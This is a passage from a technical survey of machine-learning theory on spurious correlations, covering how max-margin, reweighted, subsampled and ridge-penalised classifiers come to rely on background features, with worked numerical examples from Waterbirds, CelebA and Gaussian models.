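For example, a training set might have 3,000 examples, 300 of them in the minority, with σ_c = σ_n = 1 and a noiseless background. A classifier that uses only the background, with weight 1, fits every majority example without memorising any. Each minority example has m_i = −1 and a shortfall of 2, so memorising it adds 4 to the squared norm. The total squared norm is 1 + 4 × 300 = 1,201.

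A classifier that uses only shape has shortfalls in every group, because some animals have ambiguous shapes. Its best core weight is 0.68, and its squared norm is about 1,388. With γ² = 0.9, it memorises about 590 examples, a fifth of the data. If the minority shrinks to 30 of the 3,000 examples, the squared norm of the classifier that uses the background drops to 121, while that of the shape classifier stays the same.

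Sagawa and colleagues prove both patterns under the conditions of their main theorem. Some separator that ignores the core feature has a squared norm of at most

γ₁² + γ₂ n_min/σ_n²

and every separator that ignores the spurious feature has a squared norm of at least

γ₃ n/σ_n²

where n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the number of all training examples, and the γs are constants. The first cost grows with the minority and the second with the whole dataset.

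The max-margin classifier can combine the two features. In the case with 300 minority examples, its weights are about 0.56 on shape and 0.68 on the background, and its squared norm is about 673, roughly half that of a classifier that uses only one of the two. Its error on new minority examples is 0.58.

Dividing the cost formula by n gives an average loss on the core and spurious features, plus a ridge penalty that becomes negligible as n grows. So on new data, the classifier that fits all the training data behaves like one trained by ERM on those two features alone, with each example counted once. The majority dominates again, even though the user asked for equal group weights. The table compares the worst-group errors in the example for a large training set.

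| Majority fraction p | Reweighted, no noise features | Max-margin, many noise features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

### The theorem and its constants

The main theorem of Sagawa and colleagues covers all separators, including those that use both features. It assumes:

- p ≥ 2000/2001
- σ_c² ≥ 1
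- σ_s² ≤ 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples
- σ_n² ≤ n_maj/600²
- n_min ≥ 100

If N is large enough, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability. By contrast, with no noise features, p = 2000/2001, σ_c = 1 and σ_s = 0, the reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4 as the number of examples in both groups grows.

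The proof of the first part has two steps. The first bounds the number of majority examples the classifier can memorise. A separator that uses only the background has a squared norm of about 1.7 + 6.8 n_min/σ_n², and the max-margin classifier's norm cannot be larger. Memorising one example adds at least 0.81/σ_n² to the squared norm, so the classifier can memorise at most about 8.4 majority examples for each minority example. With 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, this is less than 0.5% of the majority.

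The second step links memorisation to error. Let S be the standard deviation of the score from the core and spurious features. Up to small corrections,

share of the majority memorised ≥ Q( (w_c + w_s − 0.1)/S )

minority error = Q( (w_c − w_s)/S )

If the memorised share is at most 0.6%, which includes an allowance for the corrections, (w_c + w_s)/S must be at least 2.51. Since σ_c is at least 1, S is at least w_c, so 2w_c/S is at most 2. Subtracting gives (w_c − w_s)/S ≤ −0.51, and the minority error is at least Q(−0.51) ≈ 0.69. The remaining corrections lower this bound to the stated 2/3.

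The conditions require at least 200,000 majority examples, and at that size the information ratio must be at least about 270. The proof also requires the dot products between noise vectors to be below σ_n²/n⁶. Since a typical dot product is σ_n²/√N, this takes more than n¹² noise features, or over 10⁶³, which is far more than any real model has.

These numbers come from the method of proof and are a poor guide to where the effect begins. By the cost formula, the worst-group error already exceeds one half at p = 0.9, and under the theorem's conditions it is close to 1. A fairer criticism is that the "underparameterised" model has no noise features and so receives exactly the two relevant numbers, whereas a small network has to extract them from pixels. Its good result also depends on reweighting, without which it would have a relative spurious weight of 3.8 (half of log 2000) and a minority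 error above 99%.

### Simulations

Sagawa and colleagues also ran simulations under much milder conditions, with 3,000 training examples, 200 input dimensions, p = 0.9 and no separate noise features. They trained a reweighted logistic regression on random non-linear functions of the input and varied the number of functions. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. In large models the worst-group error levelled off at about 55%. When each feature is averaged over its 100 coordinates, the core feature has a variance of 1 and the spurious feature 0.01. These variances are almost the same as in the worked example, for which the error formula gives 58%.

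Several variations support the explanation. A large model had the lowest worst-group error when the background signal was removed by setting its mean to zero, and also when the groups were equal in size. Another variation changed the information ratio by changing only the background noise, which leaves the best possible core-only classifier unchanged. Small models did better than large ones only when the ratio was at least about 1.

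In this model, the spurious feature (the background) is by assumption less noisy than the core feature (the shape). Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the core feature might instead be accurate but require large weights. The geometric skew can then produce a similar failure.

### Throwing away the majority

If the penalty for using shape grows with the number of majority examples, removing most of them should help. *Subsampling* discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. This keeps 3.4% of the training data for CelebA and 4.6% for Waterbirds.

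With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors on both datasets and in the simulation. On CelebA, a large subsampled network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network. Their average errors were almost equal (11.1% and 11.3%), but both were much higher than the 4.6% of ordinary ERM.

A strong ridge penalty is another way to keep a large model from fitting every training example. It substantially lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models and raised their average error somewhat, but worst-group error stayed high under ERM. Among the strongly penalised reweighted models, smaller ones still did best on CelebA and in the simulation.

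Subsampling does not beat reweighting in general. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study models with fewer parameters than examples, as is common when someone retrains only the last layer of a network. Their Gaussian model has one rare and one common class and no spurious feature, but the issue is the same. Let π be the rare class's share and δ the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. For the squared loss, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

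(1 − π)/π + ( (1 − π)/π − 1 ) × δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes, and the second is a correction that grows with the size of the model. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. If the class means are at distance 2 from zero and the noise has variance 1, the error on each class is 5.5%, compared with 9.1% for subsampling. The correction grows without limit as δ approaches 2π, and beyond that point no weight equalises the errors. Reweighting therefore gradually becomes less effective before the model is large enough to fit all the training data.

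### Losses that change the margin

Subsampling wastes data because it changes the group sizes when the real problem is that every example must reach the same score. One alternative is to demand a higher score from the minority. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analyse a loss of this kind, which Kini and colleagues had proposed earlier. For an example in group g, the loss is

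ω_g × log(1 + exp(−Δ_g × y × score + ι_g))

The factor ω_g is an ordinary group weight, ι_g shifts the score and Δ_g multiplies it. As training continues on separable data, the scores grow without limit, so ω_g and ι_g stop affecting the classifier. Δ_g still affects it, because the final classifier has the smallest norm for which y × score is at least 1/Δ_g. A small Δ_g for the minority therefore gives it a larger margin.

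Behnia and colleagues prove their results for an exponential version of this loss and Gaussian features with noise of variance 1. Let R = ‖μ_c‖² + ‖μ_s‖², and let d be the number of dimensions. If Δ_g is roughly proportional to the group's size, and ω_g and ι_g are chosen suitably, the worst-group error is at most Q(cR/√d) for some constant c. This bound tends to zero if R grows faster than √d, whatever the imbalance between the groups. They also prove that if Δ_g is the same for every group, no choice of weights and shifts can prevent a substantial error when the imbalance is severe and the spurious feature is as strong as the core feature.

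In this setting, where d is at least of order n² log n, every example has a y × score of exactly 1/Δ_g, and the weight vector is roughly the sum of y × x/Δ_g over all examples. The majority raises the spurious weight in proportion to n_maj/Δ_maj, and the minority lowers it in proportion to n_min/Δ_min. These effects cancel if Δ_g is proportional to group size. With equal Δ_g and equally strong features, the relative spurious weight is 2p − 1, or 0.8 for p = 0.9.

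In a simulation with 200 examples and equally strong features, the error with adjusted margins fell almost to zero as d increased, while the error with equal Δ_g did not fall. One numerical illustration in the paper cannot be right, because its values of n and the imbalance would leave fewer than one minority example. The contrast still holds for milder values, such as n = d^0.25, R = d^0.6 and an imbalance of d^0.225.

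The guarantee requires the core mean to be at least as long as the spurious mean, so it does not cover the case Sagawa and colleagues had in mind, where the background is much cleaner. But the cost formula suggests that adjusted margins can help there too. In the example with p = 0.9, requiring minority scores to be 5.2 times as high reduces the spurious weight to zero and the worst-group error from 0.58 to 0.16. A factor of 9, the ratio of the group sizes, is too high and gives the background a negative weight. The majority then becomes the worst group, with an error of 0.22. The factor therefore needs tuning, and the method requires group labels for the training data, as reweighting and subsampling do.

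### Label noise

Wrong labels give a classifier more to memorise. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, assume that the core features predict the true labels perfectly and that a random fraction η of the training labels is wrong. The spurious feature agrees with the true label in a fraction p of examples.

A classifier that uses only the core features must memorise the ηn wrong labels. One that uses only the spurious feature must memorise every example in which that feature disagrees with the recorded label, a fraction pη + (1 − p)(1 − η). The difference is

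n(1 − p)(1 − 2η)

With 1,000 examples, p = 0.99 and no wrong labels, the core classifier memorises nothing and the spurious classifier memorises 10 examples. With a quarter of the labels wrong, they memorise 250 and 255 examples respectively, so the noise halves the core classifier's advantage from 10 examples to 5.

Qiao and Low also assume that the core features need larger weights than the spurious one. They prove that the spurious classifier has the smaller total norm if the squared norm of the core weights exceeds that of the spurious weight by at least n(1 − p)(1 − 2η)C, where C is the average squared norm added by memorising one example. More label noise or a stronger correlation makes this condition easier to meet. More data makes it harder, because the core classifier's advantage in memorisation grows with n while the difference in weights does not. In the model of Sagawa and colleagues,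 more data in the same proportions would not help the core classifier, because the norm added by memorisation grows with n for both classifiers.

The theorem compares only two extreme classifiers and doesn't determine what the max-margin classifier does. Qiao and Low partly address this with a simulation that used 1,000 examples, p = 0.99 and 3,000 noise features. The minority error was near zero with clean labels and rose much faster than the majority error as they added wrong labels. More data reduced both errors.

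The evidence from real images was weaker. With 10% of labels wrong, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. Wrong labels can hurt a classifier in many ways, so these drops alone don't show that memorisation was the cause. Methods that resisted memorising wrong labels on Coloured MNIST had no consistent advantage on these datasets. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need few training steps and so memorise less, and that real spurious features may not be much easier to learn than the core ones. Gender, for example, may be harder to recognise in a photograph than blond hair.

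Behnia and colleagues prove that, for margin-adjusting losses, if a small constant fraction of labels is wrong, their error bound rises by only that fraction, even though the classifier fits all the wrong labels.

### Memorisation in deep networks

A deep network has no separate noise features, so researchers look for memorisation in its neurons. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces memorisation to a small share of neurons. Interfering with them considerably reduced accuracy on minority training examples but barely affected the majority. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a related result for CelebA, where changing a network's prediction took fewer neurons for minority examples than for others. Both results fit the idea that networks memorise minority examples as exceptions, but neither paper tests whether a preference for small norms causes this.

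If networks treat minority examples differently, the difference might help to find them without group labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses how y × score changes at the start of training in a simplified model. This product grows more and more slowly for every majority example, but faster and faster for a minority example if the spurious feature influences that example enough. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) instead flags examples at the end of training by how sensitive they are to perturbations. Rebalancing Waterbirds with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the method flagged about twice as many examples as the minority contains. This was a single training run on one dataset.

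### Waterbirds and CelebA since 2020

Results on both datasets have improved a great deal. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* gives these accuracies for pretrained networks with 50 layers, where SCER is the method it proposes and group DRO is an older method that trains on the group with the highest loss:

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
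|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.1% | 69.1% | 95.1% | 62.6% |
| Group DRO | 88.8% | 78.6% | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| SCER | 92.1% | 91.2% | 92.7% | 91.4% |

SCER starts from a formula for the worst-group error in a Gaussian mixture, which matches the earlier formula for the robust error. It estimates the core and spurious directions from each group's average internal representation. Its training objective combines a loss on the worst group with a penalty for weights along the spurious direction and a reward for weights along the core direction.

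When the minority is not too small, most of the improvement over ERM seems to come from the worst-group loss. On a version of Coloured MNIST with a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 10.1% for ERM, 70.7% with the worst-group loss alone and 72.8% with the full SCER method. The extra terms may matter more when the minority is very small, since with a 99% correlation SCER reached 56.0% and group DRO 38.7%.

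Reweighting has also done better than the 2020 experiments suggest. In Qiao and Low's runs without label noise, "ERM" gave the four groups equal weight, so it was a form of reweighting. With a large pretrained network and training settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on separate data, it reached worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA. These results are consistent with the theorem, because it describes a classifier that has fitted every training example and converged to the maximum margin, and a pretrained network can reach a good solution long before then.

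## Whether any interpolating classifier can avoid the spurious feature

The max-margin classifier is one of many classifiers that fit an overparameterised training set, so another might do so without relying on the background. Research on *benign overfitting* gives some reason to hope so. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) uses this term for models that fit noisy training data almost perfectly and still predict new data well.

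A model that fits noisy training data exactly can still predict well, which is called benign overfitting. Researchers understand this best for linear regression with the smallest weights that fit the data, which *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) analyses. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), it can occur when a few directions in the data contain most of the signal and very many others have variances similar to one another. The regression can then use those other directions to fit the noise in each training example, as the classifier studied by Sagawa and colleagues does with its noise features.

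These results concern in-distribution error. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) extends them to ridge regression under covariate shift, if the covariance of the new data has a suitable structure. In the Gaussian model, however, a change in θ is not a covariate shift. Wald and colleagues prove in *Malign Overfitting* that when θ changes, in some cases no interpolating classifier is robust, whatever algorithm finds it.

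### The set-up and the theorem

The learner receives N₁ examples from an environment with θ₁ = 1 and N₂ examples from an environment with another value, θ₂. It knows which environment each example came from. There are N = N₁ + N₂ examples in all, and each is a vector in d dimensions:

x = yμ_c + yθμ_s + noise

The means μ_c and μ_s are perpendicular and have lengths r_c and r_s. The noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, so its typical length is σ√d. When d is much larger than N, nearly all directions contain only noise.

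Wald and colleagues count a classifier as interpolating only if it fits the training data with a certain *normalised margin*, which is the smallest value over the training examples of

y × score / (‖w‖ σ√d)

Rescaling the weights or the data does not change this number. Some such requirement is necessary because a classifier whose error is far below 1/N in both environments will probably classify all N training examples correctly, even if it was not trained on them. Without it, a theorem about all classifiers with zero training error would have to cover the robust ones too.

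Theorem 1 applies to any sample sizes N₁ and N₂ above 65, any margin γ up to 1/(4√N), any target error ε above zero, and any θ₂ above −N₁γ/√(288N₂). The two environments must also differ enough for a learner to tell them apart. For suitable signal strengths, noise and dimension, the following three statements hold, each with probability at least 0.99:

- **A low robust error is attainable.** An algorithm that uses only the training data finds a linear classifier with a robust error below ε.
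- **Interpolation is attainable.** The average of y × x over the training data, used as a weight vector, separates the data with a normalised margin above 1/(4√N).
- **The two are incompatible.** If μ_c and μ_s point in random directions, any classifier learned from the data that separates them with margin γ has a robust error of at least one half.

The suitable values are easiest to state in units where σ√d = 1. Up to constant factors, the incompatibility result requires that

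- r_c² and r_s² are at most 1/N, so both signals are weak compared with the noise in a single example
- r_s²/r_c² is at least 1 + √N₂/(N₁γ), so the spurious signal is much stronger than the core signal
- d is at least N/(γ²N₁²r_c²).

The margin γ can be arbitrarily small, but the signal strengths and the dimension depend on it. The theorem therefore gives a difficult problem for each margin, rather than a single problem that is difficult for every margin.

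### Why the margin forces weight onto the background

The proof first considers the component of the weight vector perpendicular to all the training examples, which does not affect any training score. The learner also cannot determine from the training data where the components of μ_c and μ_s in these d − N perpendicular dimensions point, so any direction it picks there has a dot product of only about r_c/√d with μ_c and r_s/√d with μ_s. These are negligible when d is large enough.

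That leaves weight vectors built from the training examples themselves:

w = β₁y₁x₁ + β₂y₂x₂ + …

In very high dimensions the examples are almost perpendicular to each other, and each has length close to 1, so y × score for example i is approximately β_i. If w has length 1, a margin of γ therefore requires every β_i to be at least about γ. This means every example gets some weight in w, and each example from the first environment adds some of μ_s to w.

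Let B₁ and B₂ be the sums of the β_i in the two environments. The ratio of the spurious term to the core term is approximately

r = (r_s²/r_c²) × (B₁ + θ₂B₂) / (B₁ + B₂)

By the error formula, the robust error is at least one half when r is at least 1. The learner would like to make B₁ small and B₂ large, but the margin keeps B₁ above N₁γ, and the unit length of w keeps B₂ below √N₂. If θ₂ = 0, the smallest possible r is

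(r_s²/r_c²) / (1 + √N₂/(N₁γ))

This explains the condition on the ratio of the signals. With 100 examples from each environment and γ = 0.001, r_s²/r_c² must be at least 101, so the spurious mean has to be about ten times as long as the core mean. With 800 examples from the first environment, an r_s²/r_c² of 13.5 is enough. The more the first environment dominates the training data, the harder it is to fit all of its examples without using its background.

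Similarly, the condition on θ₂ is there because a clearly negative θ₂ lets the learner make the two environments' backgrounds cancel. With θ₂ = −0.5 and 100 examples from each environment, giving the second environment's examples twice the weight makes r zero, and the resulting classifier separates the data with a margin of about 0.045. In the example with γ = 0.001, the theorem therefore requires θ₂ to be at least about −0.0006.

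### A good classifier that no algorithm can find

The weight vector μ_c gives a robust interpolating classifier, so the theorem may seem to contradict itself. Suppose that r_c = 0.002 and r_s = 0.022 in the example with 100 examples from each environment. In enough dimensions, μ_c separates the training data with a margin of nearly 0.002, about twice γ, and its robust error is practically zero.

The theorem does not exclude this classifier, because a learner cannot compute it from the data and has to estimate μ_c from noisy examples. With θ₂ = 0, the average of y × x over the second environment is μ_c plus noise of length 0.1, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and μ_c is only about 0.02. In enough dimensions, the estimate is still accurate enough to classify new examples, because their noise is spread thinly over all directions. But its margin on the first environment's examples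 is only about 0.00004, far below γ.

To raise that margin, the learner would need either a much better estimate of μ_c, which it cannot get from the data, or some weight on the first environment's examples, which would also put weight on their backgrounds. The argument relies on the random directions of μ_c and μ_s, because if μ_c were fixed in advance, an algorithm could output it without looking at the data.

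Good interpolating classifiers can be rare, which can make them hard to find, but rarity alone does not stop an algorithm from finding one. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, study Gaussian classes without a spurious feature, with the distance between the classes fixed and many more dimensions than examples. They prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of the linear classifiers that fit the data have nearly the same error. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, gradient descent found classifiers with much lower error. In the theorem of Wald and colleagues, the obstacle is instead a lack of information about μ_c.

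### An algorithm in two stages

Wald and colleagues prove that a low robust error is attainable by giving an algorithm that achieves it:

1. Split the examples from each environment into two halves at random.
2. Using the first halves, compute one weight vector per environment, w₁ and w₂, as the average of y × x.
3. Apply both to the second halves, so that each example there is reduced to two scores.
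4. Choose a combination v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ that fits these examples as well as possible while satisfying an invariance condition.

In the version they analyse, positively labelled examples must have the same average score in both environments. This is a form of *equal opportunity*, a fairness criterion that requires a classifier to recognise positive cases equally well in every group.

Apart from noise, w₁ is μ_c + θ₁μ_s and w₂ is μ_c + θ₂μ_s. The combination therefore contains μ_s with the coefficient v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. For a new cow in environment e, its average score is

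(v₁ + v₂)r_c² + θ_e(v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂)r_s²

If θ₁ and θ₂ differ, the average scores are equal only when v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0, which removes the background. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5, the solution is w₂ − ½w₁, which leaves half of μ_c and none of μ_s. With θ₂ = 0, the solution is w₂ alone. If the two correlations were equal, every combination would satisfy the condition, so it would not help the algorithm choose among them.

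A robust classifier can be far from interpolating. The combination w₂ − ½w₁, for instance, gives negative weight to the training examples used to compute w₁. In the weak-signal case, each of these examples has a noise vector that affects its score far more than its shape does, so the classifier gets practically all of them wrong. In enough dimensions, it still classifies nearly all new examples from the same environment correctly.

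The second stage needs fresh examples for the same reason. On the examples used to compute w₁ and w₂, the scores mostly reflect memorised noise, so comparing their averages would reveal little about the background. The second stage adjusts only two numbers, so it can memorise little of its own data.

### Simulations and Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated data with r_c = 1, r_s = 2, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. They used 800 examples from the first environment and 100 from the second. They increased the number of dimensions, adjusted the noise so that the task remained solvable, and repeated each run with 15 random seeds. They compared their algorithm with ERM and with several methods that add an invariance penalty to the training loss, including IRM.

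In low dimensions, where no method could fit all the training data, the penalties produced classifiers considerably more robust than ERM's. As the dimension grew, every method except the two-stage algorithm reached perfect training accuracy, and the penalties lost their advantage over ERM. IRM became almost indistinguishable from ERM. The two-stage algorithm, which did not interpolate, remained robust.

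This agrees with the formula for r. A classifier that gives every training example the same weight has r = 4 × 800/900 ≈ 3.6, so its spurious term is more than three times its core term. The simulated spurious mean was only twice as long as the core mean, which suggests that the failure can occur without the extreme ratios that very small margins require.

For Waterbirds, they trained logistic regressions on random features, as Sagawa and colleagues had done. They measured the gap in the false negative rate (the share of positive examples that the classifier misses) between pictures with water backgrounds and those with land backgrounds. In an ordinary classifier, used for comparison, a penalty on this gap reduced it in small models but had no useful effect once the model had about 1,000 features and could fit all the training data. In the two-stage version, which first trained a separate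 classifier for each background, the penalty reduced the gap by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

A 20% reduction is far from the near-perfect robustness that the theorem guarantees in the Gaussian model. A classifier can also reduce the gap by missing more birds on the easier background, so the gap is an incomplete measure. The experiment is stronger evidence that interpolation disables the penalty than that the two-stage algorithm is a remedy.

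### When interpolation and robustness are compatible

Lai and Muthukumar (2024) show in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* that some interpolating classifiers do have low worst-group error. They use the Gaussian model with groups and, like Wald and colleagues, assume weak signals and many dimensions. Their classifier uses the adjusted margins that Behnia and colleagues studied, with y × score equal to 1/Δ₊ on every majority example and 1/Δ₋ on every minority example.

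Let n₊ and n₋ be the group sizes, let R be the sum of the squared lengths of the two means, and let the noise have variance 1. If the core and spurious features are equally strong, the error on group b is, up to constants,

exp(−α_b n_b R²/d), where α_b = (n_b/Δ_b²) / (n₊/Δ₊² + n₋/Δ₋²)

They prove matching upper and lower bounds, so the formula shows both the benefit and the drawback of adjusting the margins. One of their simulations has 190 majority and 10 minority examples. With equal margins, α_b n_b is 180.5 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. With each Δ proportional to its group's size, it is 9.5 for both. The minority's exponent becomes 19 times as large and the majority's shrinks by the same factor, so robustness improves but average accuracy falls. A ridge penalty changes only the constants in the bounds.

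Unlike the theorem of Wald and colleagues, this result assumes that the core feature is at least as strong as the spurious one and that the training data include labelled examples with the correlation fully reversed. In the theorem's notation, this reversal is θ₂ = −1, far below the permitted range. The learner can then cancel the effect of the backgrounds by giving more weight to the minority examples. A practitioner with labelled images of cows on sand is therefore in a better position than one with images from two countries where the association between cows and grass differs only in strength.

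Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, obtain an interpolating classifier with unequal margins by changing the loss, without setting a special target for each group. Ordinary reweighting stops working under the logistic loss because the loss's tail shrinks exponentially. They replace this tail with one that shrinks like a power of y × score, such as 1/(y × score). Gradient descent then converges to a classifier that still depends on the weights.

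Their theory covers label shift, with one common and one rare class and no spurious feature. If the common class has τ times as many examples as the rare one, they prove that the error is low when each rare example has a weight of about τ³, rather than the usual τ. With perpendicular examples, training minimises the sum of weight_i/β_i for a fixed length of w, which makes β_i proportional to the cube root of the weight. A weight of τ³ therefore gives rare examples τ times the margin of common ones. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8.

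Wang and colleagues also tested the loss on neural networks. On CelebA, which does contain a spurious correlation, and on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, it consistently did better than a reweighted version of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Test accuracy improved by up to 9%. The CelebA result does not contradict the theorem of Wald and colleagues either, since the training set includes labelled blond men.

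The theorem also needs a very large number of dimensions, which limits how directly it applies. In the example with r_c = 0.002 and θ₂ = 0, reaching a robust error of 1% by averaging 50 examples takes nearly 7 billion dimensions. The simulations show the same pattern in far fewer dimensions, so this figure probably reflects the method of proof more than the number of dimensions at which the problem begins.

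The assumption of random directions may be the least realistic. It means that the learner has no prior information about where the core feature lies. If a few hundred coordinates were known to contain the whole core feature, the learner could ignore the rest and estimate μ_c much more accurately. A pretrained image network may provide some of this information, because it has learned features that respond to the shapes of animals.

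### Neural networks

The theorem covers linear classifiers on fixed features, so it doesn't imply that a neural network with zero training error must rely on the background. A network can learn features in which the core signal is strong, and then the theorem's condition that both signals are weak doesn't hold. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that every method that produces invariant classifiers keeps doing so when the model interpolates, because this is false even for linear models.

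*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) covers a much broader class of models but studies a different kind of robustness, to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. It shows that when the target is a smooth function, any method that fits noisy training data too closely, including a deep network with nearly zero training error, has higher adversarial error than the best possible method. As in *Malign Overfitting*, the proof does not depend on the training algorithm. But the setting has no environments or spurious features, so the result supports only the general idea that interpolation can be harmless on average and harmful in the worst case.

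Networks can also fail without interpolating. The network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse learns the shortcut first even though it trains on new examples at every step and so has no fixed training set to memorise.

For deep networks, the method most similar to the two-stage algorithm is *last-layer retraining*, which trains the whole network and then refits only its final linear layer on held-out examples. One explanation for its success resembles the argument for fresh data in the two-stage algorithm. A network's features collapse towards a single point per class on its training examples but not on new ones, so new examples might reveal which features are stable. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested this explanation and found that most of the benefit comes from better group balance in the held-out data. Retraining helped much less when the held-out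 set was as unbalanced as the training set. Fresh data alone are therefore not enough. Wald and colleagues' two-stage algorithm can use fresh data with the same correlations as the training data because it also compares environments.

A second stage may be unnecessary in some tasks. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) developed losses that push all examples towards similar margins, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. The paper's argument covers tasks where the stable feature determines the label. In the Gaussian example with 100 examples per environment, equal margins would not help, because equal β_i give r ≈ 60. Whether a real network is closer to those tasks or to the Gaussian example depends on how clearly its features represent the core signal, which the theorem takes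 as given.

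## How ridge penalties and random features create reliance

A ridge penalty adds λ times the squared size of the weights to the training loss. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, it made reweighted classifiers more robust. In linear regression, it can instead reduce robustness by making a model use the spurious feature when it would otherwise ignore it.

### A measure of reliance

In the regression model of Bombari and Mondelli, the label is a number of any size and depends only on the core features:

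y = ⟨w*, x_c⟩ + noise

Here w* is the vector of true weights. The spurious features x_s correlate with x_c, and both have mean zero.

Their measure of reliance is the covariance between the label y and the model's output f when the core features x̃_c come from an unrelated example:

C = Cov( f(x̃_c, x_s), y )

In a linear model, the replaced core features add nothing to this covariance because they are independent of y. The covariance is therefore C = ⟨w_s, Σ_sc w*⟩, where Σ_sc contains the covariances between the spurious and core features. If C is positive, the output is still positively correlated with the original label, even though the core features that determined it have been replaced.

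Least squares without a penalty has an average C of zero when the data determine a unique solution. To see how a penalty changes this, take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, with correlation α between them and true weights (1, 0). With unlimited data, ridge regression minimises

(w_c − 1)² + w_s² + 2α(w_c − 1)w_s + λ(w_c² + w_s²)

The first three terms are the prediction error that the weights add to the unavoidable noise. At (1, 0) this added error is zero, but the penalty is λ. A small cut in the core weight reduces the penalty and barely raises the error. A small spurious weight then makes up for part of the lost core weight and adds very little penalty, because the penalty is quadratic. With α = 0.9, the weights (0.5, 0.31) have a squared norm of 0.35 instead of 1 and still predict fairly well while the correlation holds.

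### The effective penalty

With limited data, the trained weights also depend on the sample. Theorem 1 of Bombari and Mondelli shows that in high dimensions C is nevertheless close to a fixed value with high probability. This is the value that ridge regression would give with unlimited data and an *effective penalty* τ in place of λ. If s₁, s₂, … are the variances of the data along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix) and n is the number of examples, τ solves

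τ = λ + (τ/n) × Σ_j s_j/(s_j + τ)

Each term of the sum lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for directions whose variance is well above τ, so the sum is roughly the number of directions the model has to fit. τ rises further above λ when there are more of these directions per example. In the example with α = 0.9, τ = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.093 with ten examples per feature and to λ = 0.064 with two.

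The two-feature solution carries over to many features if each core coordinate has its own spurious partner, with correlation α, and w* has length 1. Solving for the weights gives

**C = α²τ / [(1 + τ)² − α²]**

The table shows this for α = 0.9, with the weights as multiples of the true core weight.

| Effective penalty τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Relative spurious weight | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
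| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

C is zero without a penalty and tends to zero again as the penalty grows. It peaks at τ = √(1 − α²), where it equals (1 − √(1 − α²))/2. The peak is 0.07 for α = 0.5, 0.28 for α = 0.9 and 0.43 for α = 0.99.

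The fall after the peak is somewhat misleading. It happens because a very strong penalty shrinks all the weights, so the output hardly varies and cannot covary much with anything. But the relative spurious weight keeps rising towards α, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the output would rely more on the spurious feature with every increase in the penalty.

τ can stay positive even when λ is zero. If there are more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the data, and the smallest of them behaves like a ridge solution with a positive τ. With half as many examples as features, the equation gives τ = √(1 − α²), the value at which C peaks. Unpenalised least squares therefore protects against spurious correlations only when there is enough data to determine the weights.

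### Simplicity as variance

Bombari and Mondelli relate C to two properties of the covariance matrix. The first is the eigenvalues of the spurious features' covariance, Σ_ss, which indicate how "simple" those features are. The second is the *Schur complement*, Σ_ss − Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cs, which is the covariance left in the spurious features once the core features are fixed. It is small when the core features almost determine the spurious ones.

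Both effects are visible in the example if the spurious feature has variance v instead of 1. The formula becomes

C = α²vτ / [(1 + τ)(v + τ) − α²v]

With α = 0.9 and τ = 0.44, C is 0.05 for v = 0.1, 0.28 for v = 1 and 0.51 for v = 10. The correlation, and hence the information in the feature, is the same in all three cases. C rises because a feature with a larger variance needs a smaller weight to change the output by the same amount, and the penalty depends only on the weight.

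This is why a spurious feature with a few strong directions is simpler than one spread over many. Suppose a background has a total variance of 10, all in one direction that has correlation 0.9 with the label's signal. If the same variance and correlation are instead spread evenly over 100 directions, the combination that best predicts the signal has a variance of only 0.1, and C drops from 0.51 to 0.05.

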